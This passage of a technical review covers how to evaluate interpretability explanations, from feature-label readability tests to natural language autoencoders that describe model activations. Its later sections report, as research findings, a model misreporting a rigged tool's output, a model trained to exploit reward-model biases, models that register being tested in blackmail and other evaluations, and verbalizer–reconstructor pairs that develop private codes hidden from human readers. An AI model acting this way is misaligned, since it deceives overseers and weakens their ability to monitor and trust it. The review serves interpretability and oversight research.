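The second requirement is validity, meaning that a score measures what it is supposed to measure. The table gives each score's Spearman rank correlation with the human ratings.

| Automatic score | Human ratings of input side | Human ratings of output side |
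|---|---|---|
| EmbCos on input tokens | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| EmbCos on output tokens | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4 simulation score | 0.67 | 0.12 |

On the input side, EmbCos and GPT-4 are practically tied, with GPT-4 slightly ahead on Pearson correlation (0.70 against 0.68). But EmbCos gives the same answer every time, can use over 2,000 text samples per concept where GPT-4 used fewer than 100, and costs far less. GPT-4 scoring cost about $1 per concept, so scoring a dictionary of 16,000 features would cost about $16,000. Prices have since fallen steeply. Boggust and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o-mini could label all of the roughly 320,000 features in a set of GPT-2 dictionaries for about $65, although scoring the labels would cost extra.

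Validity also requires that measures of different things not correlate too strongly. Li and colleagues' readability measures correlated only weakly (0.0 to 0.3) with their faithfulness measures, which record how much altering a concept changes the model's output. A readable concept may therefore have little effect on the output. The result does not show whether labels for readable concepts are true, because neither kind of measure uses a label.

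Li and colleagues acknowledge that coherence is only one part of readability, that their models were small, and that rigorous work still needs human raters. The embeddings also came from the model under study, so EmbCos measures similarity within that model, which may differ from similarity as people judge it. A concept can also be readable without being coherent. Suppose a feature's top ten tokens are five words for dogs and five for taxes, with a similarity of 1 within each group and 0 between them. The average similarity is 0.44 because 20 of the 45 pairs match, even though "dogs or taxes" is easy to understand.

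### Finding the example that does not belong

In a later test, people use the common thread between texts instead of rating it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, show an evaluator five short texts. Four activate a feature, and the fifth activates only other features. The evaluator has to find this intruder, and guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The test needs no label for the feature, which fits their view that a person can understand a feature intuitively without being able to put its meaning into words.

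They took the test themselves on 56 features from a small language model and found the intruder 65% of the time, or 78% when the texts came from the feature's strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs.

Paulo and Belrose also tried an embedding score that takes little compute, but it correlated at only 0.48 with the human results. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' findings, because Li and colleagues compared individual tokens, while Paulo and Belrose compared whole passages with a small embedding model that probably gave little weight to the tokens on which the feature fired.

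Both tests use examples that the network has already produced, and a group of examples can look coherent without helping a reader predict what will happen on new text. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) measures how often new texts written to activate a feature do so. Eight features had label scores above 0.9 but did not respond to any of the new texts, though the way the texts began may explain three of these failures. Other features had label scores of 0.6 or less but responded to at least 80% of the new texts, and most of them looked easy to interpret.

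### A structured language for labels

Boggust and colleagues built a formal language, called semantic regexes, with three basic elements. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches a word in all its forms, and a "field" matches a category such as colors. Labels can put these in sequence, list alternatives, make parts optional or restrict them to a context such as politics. For example, `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` describes a feature that fires on times followed by "p.m."

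The median structured label was 41 characters long, compared with 139 for the better of two free-text methods and 55 for the other. To test consistency, Boggust and colleagues labeled each feature five times from different examples. The structured labels were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 0% for the better free-text method and 12.2% for the other. Exact matching favors short labels in a restricted language because they leave little room for rewording.

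The claim that the labels are as accurate as ordinary sentences holds for some scores but not others. The table compares the better free-text method (first number) with the structured language (second number). GPT-4o-mini both wrote and scored the labels.

| Score | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B, 16,000 features | Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.70 / 0.68 | 0.59 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.47 |
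| Detection | 0.86 / 0.81 | 0.86 / 0.79 | 0.85 / 0.79 |
| Purity | 0.78 / 0.66 | 0.77 / 0.58 | 0.75 / 0.59 |
| Faithfulness | 0.52 / 0.37 | 0.49 / 0.38 | 0.40 / 0.28 |

Clarity is about equal, so a model can use either kind of label to write text that activates the feature. The lower purity suggests that the structured labels more often omit some of what activates the feature. Part of the gap may come from the scorer, which had only a short description of the new language and sometimes misread it.

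Boggust and colleagues also tested the labels on 24 AI experts from their organization, using 12 GPT-2 features. Each participant saw three features with structured labels and three others with free-text labels. For each feature, participants wrote three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that should not. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the near miss's activation, so participants did well only if they knew where the feature stops firing.

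Structured labels did as well or better on 9 of the 12 features. Some of the free-text labels misled people with extra detail. One feature fired on "expected to", but its label added that the phrase often indicates anticipation. A participant therefore wrote a sentence that only mentioned the phrase as a near miss, and the feature fired strongly. Short labels also misled people. A feature for days of the week fired strongly only within full sentences, but its label didn't say so, and many people wrote single words such as "Monday".

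The study was small. Boggust and colleagues also chose features for which both labels were accurate, so their results show how the format affects readers when a label is right, but not whether either format helps them notice a wrong label.

### Separating "this is clear" from "I can predict it"

A user test should include both a clarity rating and a prediction test, because they measure different things. It should also count how many of the readers' predictions match the label's meaning and how many match the feature's behavior.

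The feature from the first section fires on words for dogs and cats. Suppose readers see a label for it and predict its response to 20 new passages, five each about dogs, cats, horses and furniture. The figures are invented.

| Label | Clarity rating (1 to 5) | Predictions that fit the label's meaning | Predictions that fit the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words for dogs and cats | 4.9 | 20 | 20 |
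| Words for dogs | 4.9 | 20 | 15 |
| Words for horses | 4.9 | 20 | 5 |
| Words for dogs and similar pets | 4.5 | 16 | 16 |
| Words for *Canis familiaris* and *Felis catus* | 1.8 | 11 | 11 |

The third column measures readability, meaning whether people understood the label as its writer intended. "Words for horses" is perfectly readable but almost entirely wrong. "Words for dogs and similar pets" seems clear, but some readers include horses, which the writer did not intend. The last label is true and complete but unreadable for people who do not know the Latin names. We could not tell a misunderstood label from a false one using the fourth column alone.

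To run such a test:

1. Decide who the readers are and what they need the explanation for.
2. Draw features at random from the whole dictionary, so that the sample includes poor labels.
3. Choose new passages, including near misses. Write down which ones each label is meant to pick out, then run the network to see which ones activate the feature.
4. Show readers the label, ask how clear it is, and only then ask for predictions. Don't reveal the right answers until the end.
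5. Give other readers the same passages with no label or with another feature's label. The difference in accuracy shows how much the label helped.

*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports a prediction test with five medical experts and 30 features from a system that retrieves medical texts. The experts read a label and a passage, then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 4 ("definitely yes") whether the feature would fire. Their averaged ratings were right for 27 of 30 passages. In all three errors, the feature fired when the experts expected it not to, which happens when labels are too narrow.

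This is good evidence that specialists can use the labels. But the features came from the 60 with the highest automated scores, so the result does not describe a typical feature. With 30 passages, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy is about 73% to 98%. Averaging five people's answers can also hide how well one person would do alone.

### What user studies usually measure

Most user studies ask people for their opinions instead of testing their predictions. The three reviews below mainly cover systems that help people make decisions, such as diagnostic tools, but their lessons also apply to labels for features.

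*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* examined 82 studies, 33 of which measured users' understanding. These most often relied on users' own reports, although people tend to overestimate how well they understand things. Only two studies used questionnaires to find out how users thought the model worked. The review distinguishes understanding an explanation from understanding the model. In one study, most medical experts found the charts easy to read and could pick out the main factors, but did not understand how the model reached its predictions.

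*Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* covers 77 user studies from 73 papers in many fields. Researchers measured trust in the system in 46 studies, understanding of the system in 31, satisfaction with the explanation in 22 and performance on a task in 20. The search terms included "trust" and "understandable", which probably raised the first two figures. According to the review, users can find an explanation understandable and trustworthy even if it misrepresents the model. Only 19 of the 73 papers shared an evaluation framework with another paper in the sample, so their results are hard to compare.

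Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*, reviewed 65 studies and found that "understandability" usually meant how easy users thought the system was to understand. Researchers had validated only 5 of the 18 questionnaires that measured it. Users rated the explanation's usefulness or their satisfaction with it in only 26 of the studies. A system can therefore get good ratings even if its explanations contribute nothing.

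### Readable to whom

Readability depends on the reader, so a single readability score may not apply to everyone who uses an explanation. A biologist could easily read the Latin label above, and the medical experts could use labels that most people wouldn't understand. The healthcare review describes a study in which the most experienced users gained the most from explanations, while the least experienced did worse with them. An average over both groups would not have shown this difference.

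Evaluators can specify the reader and the task, as they would when evaluating a textbook. Mangold and colleagues recommend identifying the user group before building the system, then choosing the goals, research questions and measures, in that order. A result such as "engineers who had never seen this dictionary predicted 85% of cases correctly" is meaningful even though biologists might score differently.

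Researchers often evaluate explanations without testing them on the intended users. In 33 of the 77 studies in *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, the participants were lay people who were not the system's intended users. Such studies can still reveal confusing wording, but they can't show that the intended users would understand the explanation.

Specifying the reader limits each score to one group and one task. Length and coherence scores are also worth reporting because they are easier to compare across studies. Readability can also change with training. Boggust and colleagues' participants learned the structured language from a short description and one example, so a format that looks difficult at first may be readable after a few minutes.

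### Why language-model judges need checking against people

A language model used in place of human readers may draw on far more knowledge than they have. It would interpret the Latin label as easily as the English one, so the test would miss the readability problem it is meant to detect.

Judges can also succeed without using the explanation. *ConSim* (2025) uses language models in place of users to test whether explanations help predict a classifier's answers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of test with several models of up to 15 billion parameters. The classifier was right on half of the test items, so a judge that always gave the true answer would score 0.5. On several datasets, a judge that received only the task and the class names, with no explanation, scored above 0.7, so it must have repeated at least 40% of the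 classifier's mistakes.

Adding explanations changed the scores only a little. In a test about professions, one method described the concept for "dentist" with words such as "professor" and "scholarship", while another used "dentistry" and "teeth". Both had the same average score, 0.712.

Replacing the class names with codes such as "Class 0" can stop judges from solving the task directly. But when Poché and colleagues did this, the best scores came from an explanation that revealed which profession each code stood for and nothing about how the classifier worked. They recommend including this explanation as a baseline, using several judges, and testing mainly on difficult tasks and on the classifier's mistakes. Larger models might use explanations better.

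Agreement between language-model judges does not show that they agree with people. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language-model judges rated the coherence of features from 1 to 5 without knowing which dictionary each came from, and their ratings correlated at 0.74. The four stronger models in Paulo and Belrose's intruder test correlated at 0.85 to 0.91 with one another but only 0.77 to 0.84 with the human evaluator. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, reached 0.64.

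High agreement with people should also be compared with a baseline. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini matched human judgments 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. If both figures describe the same yes-or-no judgments, and the model and the people answered "yes" about equally often, then roughly 95% of the answers were the same. A judge that always gave that answer would have matched people about 95% of the time. Evaluators should therefore balance the test items or report a statistic that corrects for chance, such as Cohen's kappa.

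It also matters what people were asked to judge. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated the plausibility of explanations for 40 features without seeing the system's scores or each other's ratings. They agreed closely on which explanations passed (kappa 0.83), and the system's score matched each researcher's verdict on more than 92% of the features. This validates the score as a measure of plausibility. To validate a judge of readability, an evaluator should have both people and the judge predict new cases from the same labels, then check whether the same labels are hard for both to use.

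## Free-text explanations of activations, judged on each criterion

An evaluator can check a feature's label against thousands of inputs, because the label predicts which of them will activate the feature. A free-text description of one activation makes no such prediction, and it may contain ten claims about one point in a text, each of which needs its own check. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which produced the description of the carrot couplet in the first section, are scored on how well another model can rebuild the activation from the description. This score seems to offer such a check, and much of the research since Anthropic introduced NLAs in May 2026 concerns what evaluators can learn from it.

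### How the two models learn

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make an NLA from two copies of the language model they want to explain. The verbalizer reads a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with the activation in the place where the embedding of one special token would normally go. It then writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the passages, and a learned linear map with a constant offset turns its own last activation into an estimate of the original. The two models learn to minimize

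$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(a)}\left[\lVert a - R(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $a$ is the activation, scaled to length 1, $z$ is a text drawn from the verbalizer $V$, and $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's estimate.

Plain copies of the model do badly at first because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read texts cut off at random points and describe what a language model would probably be thinking about at each cutoff. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse, which brought the fraction of variance explained to about 0.3 to 0.4. In the main phase, reinforcement learning rewarded the verbalizer for texts from which the reconstructor could recover the activations, while a penalty kept its style close to that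 of the summaries. This raised the fraction to between 0.6 and 0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

The loss does not require the text to be true or even readable. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the variance explained went up.

### Completeness

By the measure used for sparse autoencoders, the texts account for most of the variance, but some passages contribute far more than others. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, trained NLAs on the open model Qwen2.5-7B. They cite earlier work in which deleting the last paragraph, which describes the final token, ruined the reconstruction, while deleting the other two barely affected it. An NLA they trained to write only that last paragraph reached 0.67, against 0.70 for the full version. The paragraphs on topic and style add little to the score, though a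 reader may care about them more.

Another way to measure completeness is to ask questions that a good description should answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five sets of questions, and scores rose during training for all three Claude models. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% for the Opus 4.6 NLA on one classification task. They note that a model reading the original input would probably do well on all five sets, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing NLAs.

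*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A judge model that saw only the explanation answered 79% to 86% of questions about properties of the source text such as topic and tense. It picked the true continuation from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time.

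Knowing the topic might be enough for many of these answers, so Lek and colleagues also paired texts that share almost everything except the answer. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" differ on who lent the book. If $z$ explains the right text, $z'$ explains its partner and $y$ is the correct answer, the score is

$$\log \frac{p(y \mid z)}{p(y \mid z')}$$

An explanation that mentions only the loan of a book scores zero. In three NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained themselves, the score rose from 0.6–1.1 after the supervised start to 1.2–2.4 within a few hundred updates. These figures look large partly because the logarithm gives more weight to a fall in probability than to an equal rise. If $z$ raises the probability of the correct answer from 50% to 80%, it adds 0.47 to the score, but if $z'$ lowers it from 50% to 20%, it adds 0.92. The gain over having no explanation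 is easier to interpret, since it corresponds to a typical probability of about 60% to 67% after the supervised start and 68% to 82% later, compared with 50% for guessing.

An explanation can answer the questions an evaluator anticipated and still leave things out. In a test that tempts a model to commit blackmail, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The explanations mentioned this less often than the model's own responses did, partly because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. But even at tokens next to the remark, the explanations did not mention the suspicion. What an explanation omits can also depend on the layer. For a model trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, an NLA reading a layer just before the midpoint mentioned reward models, while NLAs reading a later layer did not. So when an explanation doesn't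 mention a plan, that is only weak evidence that the model has none.

### Three things a claim can be about

Correctness is harder to judge, because a single explanation can mix claims about different things. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) separates truths about the input, truths determined by the activation, and truths about the model's whole process, such as what it plans. For the carrot couplet, "the text contains the words 'Wearing my white jacket'" is a false claim about the input. "The activation encodes the word 'rabbit'" is a claim about the activation, and "the model plans to end the next line on 'rabbit'" is a claim about the process.

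A claim can be true of the source text but false of the activation, because the model may have discarded that detail. A claim can also correctly describe the activation when the text doesn't support it. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the NLA's texts described the user as a native Russian speaker well before the model switched languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. A judge comparing the explanation with the message would have marked "native Russian speaker" as unsupported, though it was probably a correct report of what the model had inferred.

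### How many claims the source supports

A confabulation is a claim that the source text contradicts or does not support. Lek and colleagues counted confabulations by having a judge model split each explanation into separate claims and look for evidence in the source. The judge skipped predictions about later text and claims about hidden computation.

| Released NLA | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the explanation's tokens in such claims |
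|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% |

One source text gave a singer's stage name and then his real name. The explanation was right that a real name was coming, but the three names it gave were all wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw the same pattern in Claude, where claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details. For Opus 4.6, Zhang and Turner report figures of 64% for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details.

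Studies differ on whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the confabulation rate stayed roughly flat for the Claude models. Lek and colleagues found that it rose in all three open models they trained on. Zhang and Turner also found that accuracy declined, with the share of plausible claims falling from 21% after the initial supervised stage to 7.6% at the end of training.

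The most striking figure in this dispute is also the least informative. Lek and colleagues report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between variance explained and a confabulation index:

$$I(t) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{C(t)}{C(0)} + \frac{D(t)}{D(0)}\right]$$

$C$ is the share of unsupported or contradicted claims, $D$ is the number of writing defects, and $t$ is the time in training. If $C$ rises from 75% to 82% while $D$ doubles, the index rises by about 0.55, but only 0.05 of that comes from confabulation. Any two quantities that rise during training will also correlate.

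The separate measurements are better evidence. Two groups using different judges found a rise in open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so it is reasonable to expect one in such models. The Claude result may still be right for Claude, since the target models, starting summaries, test texts and judges all differed. Anyone training an NLA should measure confabulation at several checkpoints rather than assume the last one is best.

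The reconstruction score does not reveal this problem. Zhang and Turner had Claude write deliberately false summaries and used them for the initial supervised training. By the end of training, the resulting NLA explained 0.68 of the variance, against 0.70 for the normal one, although only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. The score may have stayed high because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word correctly. Another possible reason is that the reconstructor can learn from falsehoods that vary regularly with the input, such as those produced by the method in an earlier section that always swaps "dog" and "cat".

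Training removes useless text. When every starting summary ended with a call to destroy Carthage, the verbalizer stopped writing that sentence within the first 100 of its 780 updates. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false sentence may help the reconstructor, so training won't necessarily remove it.

### Flipping one claim at a time

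If a good overall score says so little about individual claims, the evaluator can test them one by one. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changes a single claim to a false alternative, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether the reconstruction gets worse. The score is

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\cos(\hat{a}, a) - m}{1 - m}$$

where $\hat{a}$ is the reconstruction and $m$ is the average cosine between reconstructions and the wrong activations. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is a different scale from variance explained. If $m$ is 0.5 and the original text gives a cosine of 0.92, then $\tilde{r}$ is 0.84. If flipping "dog" to "cat" lowers the cosine to 0.915, $\tilde{r}$ drops by 0.01. Dingeto calls a claim grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold.

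For the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, $\tilde{r}$ averaged 0.84, but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05 (4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10). Reconstruction held up under paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend more on the general meaning than on particular facts.

The 2% is a lower bound because the test misses a lot. In a control, the method recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Repetition may also hide a claim's role. If two passages both imply that the text is about dogs, flipping one may change little, as with the backup inputs in the deletion tests. Many of the facts may not be in the activation, since probes recovered specific facts only about a third as well as the general meaning.

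Grounding and truth are separate properties, so each claim falls into one of four groups.

| | True of the source | False of the source |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction depends on the claim | Best-supported kind of claim | Possible private code |
| No detectable dependence | May be true, but the score is no evidence for it | Confabulation that the score misses |

Denamganaï tests the same weakness by comparing whole explanations. Another model rewrote explanations to change one claim, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". The reconstructor then turned the original and changed versions into activations to see which was closer to the real one. The original was closer in all 320 comparisons with explanations of other conversations, but in only 60.2% of comparisons with versions that had one changed claim. The 95% interval for that figure, 47% to 73%, includes the 50% expected from guessing.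 Light paraphrases that kept every claim increased the reconstruction error by 1.78 degrees on average, while the false versions increased it by only 0.06 degrees.

This experiment assumes that the original explanation is true, but Lek and colleagues found that the source supported only about 7% of the claims from a released NLA on the same Qwen model. Many of the comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, giving even a perfect judge no reason to prefer the original. Dingeto's test has a similar problem, because replacing one invented detail with another may not necessarily make the reconstruction worse. Both results show that the score does not establish that specific claims are true, but it could detect changes to true claims more often than these tests found. An evaluator can check this by flipping only claims that the source supports.

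Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closer to this when they deleted claims. Removing true claims hurt the reconstruction more than removing false ones, and removing false claims related to the topic hurt it more than removing unrelated false ones. But the differences were too noisy to use on individual claims.

### Private codes and the independent reconstructor

A claim that is false but grounded may be part of a private code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor. Suppose each story contains a key, a lamp or a rope, and the verbalizer writes "lamp" whenever the object is a key. The reconstructor can learn that "lamp" means a key. The score will then be excellent, even though a human reader will misidentify the object every time.

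Dingeto looked for such codes in small models trained on stories and marketplace scenes built from templates, where the true content of every activation was known. The codes appeared in all five standard training runs. For the affected details, the share of claims that were grounded exceeded the share that were true by 0.30 to 0.80.

To confirm that the two models had developed their own convention, Dingeto swapped in an independent reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's texts. Grounding on the coded details fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims stayed grounded. If the new reconstructor had simply been worse, grounding on the true claims should have fallen too.

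Larger NLAs show little sign of hiding information in particular words or phrasings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and the variance explained fell only slightly. In Denamganaï's tests, a typical rewrite by an outside model moved the reconstruction by 2.1% of the distance to the reconstruction from another conversation's explanation, although 5% of rewrites moved it by more than a quarter of that distance. Shuffling the words moved it by about 15%.

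But paraphrasing cannot detect every code. If the verbalizer always writes "lamp" to mean a key, a faithful paraphrase will still mention a lamp, and the reconstructor will still recover the key. The independent reconstructor is a better test for this kind of code, but it requires training another model.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

Even a true and grounded claim may not explain what the activation does. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a text that says an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to reproduce the activation. The second claim describes the activation's role, but replacing it with a false one changes the score only to the extent that the new words change the reconstruction.

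Their second example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas, but only the first suggests how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. Earlier researchers tested that route by replacing the Texas feature with one for California, and the model then answered "Sacramento". Reconstruction doesn't include such a test.

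Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading explanations for themes, using them to form hypotheses and testing these by other means, rather than treating reconstruction as proof. In one case, a rigged tool returned 492, but Opus 4.6 reported its own answer of 491. The NLA's explanation was that the model had worked out its answer in advance, and a separate method for tracing causes inside the model supported this.

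They also used the explanations themselves to intervene. In the text for the carrot couplet, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching edits to related words. They then computed

$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z), \qquad a \rightarrow a + \alpha\,\lVert a \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The intervention succeeded about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" becoming the most common endings. In another experiment, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation and steering with the difference produced more odd numbers than a random vector did. The original behavior was fragile, though, and did not seem to reproduce through the public version of the model.

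Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments connect the activation to the output. They doubt that this shows a belief about rewards, because a representation of the instructions or a tendency toward certain outputs could respond in the same way. In the rhyme experiment, a vector pointing from "rabbit" to "mouse" might make the model write "mouse" even if the original text had been wrong about the plan. Applying the same vector at tokens where no plan should exist would help rule this out.

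The same dispute applies to claims that a model knows it is being tested. Explanations mentioned testing in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those evaluations the model never mentioned it in its own output. Steering the model toward or away from the idea of a test changed the rate as expected, and more realistic prompts tended to lower it. Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of artificial wording or benchmark formatting would behave the same way. The experiments are good evidence that the model represents some difference between tests and ordinary use, but weaker evidence that "it believes this is a test" is the right description.

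A verbalizer can also add facts from its own training. If an activation encodes only "Dallas", the verbalizer may mention Texas because it learned that Dallas is in Texas, even if the target model never computed the state. Lek and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues for the finding that descriptions of activations can reflect the verbalizer's own knowledge, and Dingeto cites it for the finding that many of the usual tasks can be solved without access to the target model's internals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that a verbalizer has less to infer from when it sees one activation instead of the whole text, but they concede that it could still go beyond what the activation encodes. One control is to give the source text to a model with no access to the activation and count how many of the same claims it makes.

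Šekrst and Geld suggest reporting the parts of an explanation that identify an activation separately from the parts that describe its role. If editing the description of the role doesn't change the reconstruction, the evaluator marks that description as unverified. If it does, the evaluator steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and checks whether the model's behavior fits the description. They would require this check before anyone relies on the claim in an audit, but not when someone is only looking for ideas.

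### Continuity as a check on individual claims

Neighboring tokens in a text often have related activations, so their explanations should share some claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often claims in the final token's explanation also appeared in the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. This check needs no source text, so it could be useful for claims about the model's process, but they validated it only on claims about the input.

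A claim can also recur because the verbalizer tends to repeat it regardless of the text. Early in training, the sentence about Carthage would have recurred at every token. The evaluator can test for this by checking whether the claim also appears in explanations of unrelated texts.

A claim that appears only once may still be true. In the rigged-tool example, references to deception appeared only at the token where the model misreported the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model noticed the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive. Discarding every claim that appeared only once would have removed this evidence.

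NLAs do well on the companion test of whether different activations get different explanations. Given one explanation and 40 activations from different conversations, Denamganaï's method picked the right activation 95% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. A full continuity test would also compare explanations of activations known to be close. Because the verbalizer samples its words at random, it should first explain the same activation several times, to show how much explanations vary for an unchanged activation.

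### Readability

Writing quality fell steadily as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their NLAs. They did not find this surprising, because the reward does not depend on writing quality. Lek and colleagues measured this decline by having a judge model count unclear wording, contradictions within the text, and filler. In the three models they trained on, standard training added 0.71 to 1.00 defects per explanation.

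Some defects in an explanation may help the reconstructor. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed contradictory claims to make explanations coherent, the variance explained fell substantially. Three wrong guesses at a singer's real name are confusing to read, but together they may convey that the text is about to reveal a name. A cleaner explanation could therefore be easier to read but less complete.

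Length is another obstacle. A Claude NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 1,000-token response would produce about half a million tokens. The developers consider it impractical to run NLAs over every token of transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. These measures of the text do not show how well people understand it. Measuring understanding would require a prediction test like the one in the previous section, with readers using an explanation to predict how the model will continue.

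### Three proposed remedies

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss. For activations and estimates of length 1, the smallest error that any reconstructor can achieve from a text $z$ is

$$\min_{\lVert u \rVert = 1} \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert a - u \rVert^2 \mid z\right] = 2 - 2\,\lVert \mathbb{E}[a \mid z] \rVert$$

The smallest possible error depends only on the average of the activations compatible with the text. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A text that narrows this to left or right is informative, but the average of the two remaining directions is still zero, so the smallest possible error stays at 2.

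The proposed alternative, Flow-NLA, adds noise to the activation and has the reconstructor remove it using the text. If the noisy activation lies between "up" and "right", a text that says "left or right" now helps, because it rules out "up". The table compares Flow-NLA with standard training.

| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims: standard | Flow-NLA | Writing defects per explanation: standard | Flow-NLA |
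|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

Accuracy on questions about the source text changed by at most one percentage point, so the improvement did not come from saying less. But most claims still had no support in the source text, and the new reward does not directly favor true claims.

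Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes how the target model is trained. Small linear classifiers predict chosen facts about the text from the model's activations, and their loss is added to the usual training loss. This pushes the model to store those facts where a probe can find them. With the template data, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, 44% to 46% of the words the verbalizer reported from the context were actually in it, compared with about 6% without RECAP. A separate probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without RECAP.

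When RECAP covered 64 chosen words, its effect on Pythia's language modeling was too small to distinguish from zero. But the method works only for facts someone has chosen in advance, and it can't explain an existing model without further training. The stored facts also had almost no effect on Pythia's behavior, so a correct report of them would reveal little about how the model reaches its outputs.

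In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) propose AVPO, a method designed to recover the source text from the activation and leave question answering to a separate model. They generate several candidate texts, score them for general meaning, details, and matching names and numbers, and train the system to prefer the better candidates. In their main comparison, which did not include an NLA, AVPO beat the strongest earlier method by up to 17.1 percentage points on general meaning and 9.3 on details.

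Its outputs also became more repetitive. With Llama-3.1-8B as the target and a smaller model as the decoder, the share of outputs in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats rose from 1.5% to 36.6%. The same judge model supplied the training rewards and the final scores, which may have inflated the gains. The rewards also compare each output with the source text, so they would discourage the decoder from correctly reporting a false inference by the target model, such as that an English-speaking user was Russian.

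## Checking the measures and assembling the evaluation

A bad score can mean that either the explanation or the measure is bad. Evaluators cannot check a measure against the true explanation, so they test whether the measure gives consistent results, or try it on explanations whose quality they already know.

### Testing whether a measure is consistent

Psychologists' tests of reliability, which Li and colleagues used on readability scores, can also show whether measures of correctness give consistent results. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) applied such tests to three measures of importance maps. Two delete pixels cumulatively, one starting with the most important and the other with the least important. The third deletes each pixel on its own and correlates the pixels' importance with the effects of deleting them.

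They scored maps from four explanation methods and an edge detector on 10,000 small photographs. Each photograph acts like an examiner who ranks the five methods, and Krippendorff's alpha shows how well the examiners agree:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give 0. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the experiment was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which was easy to rank consistently. The single-pixel measure never exceeded 0.18.

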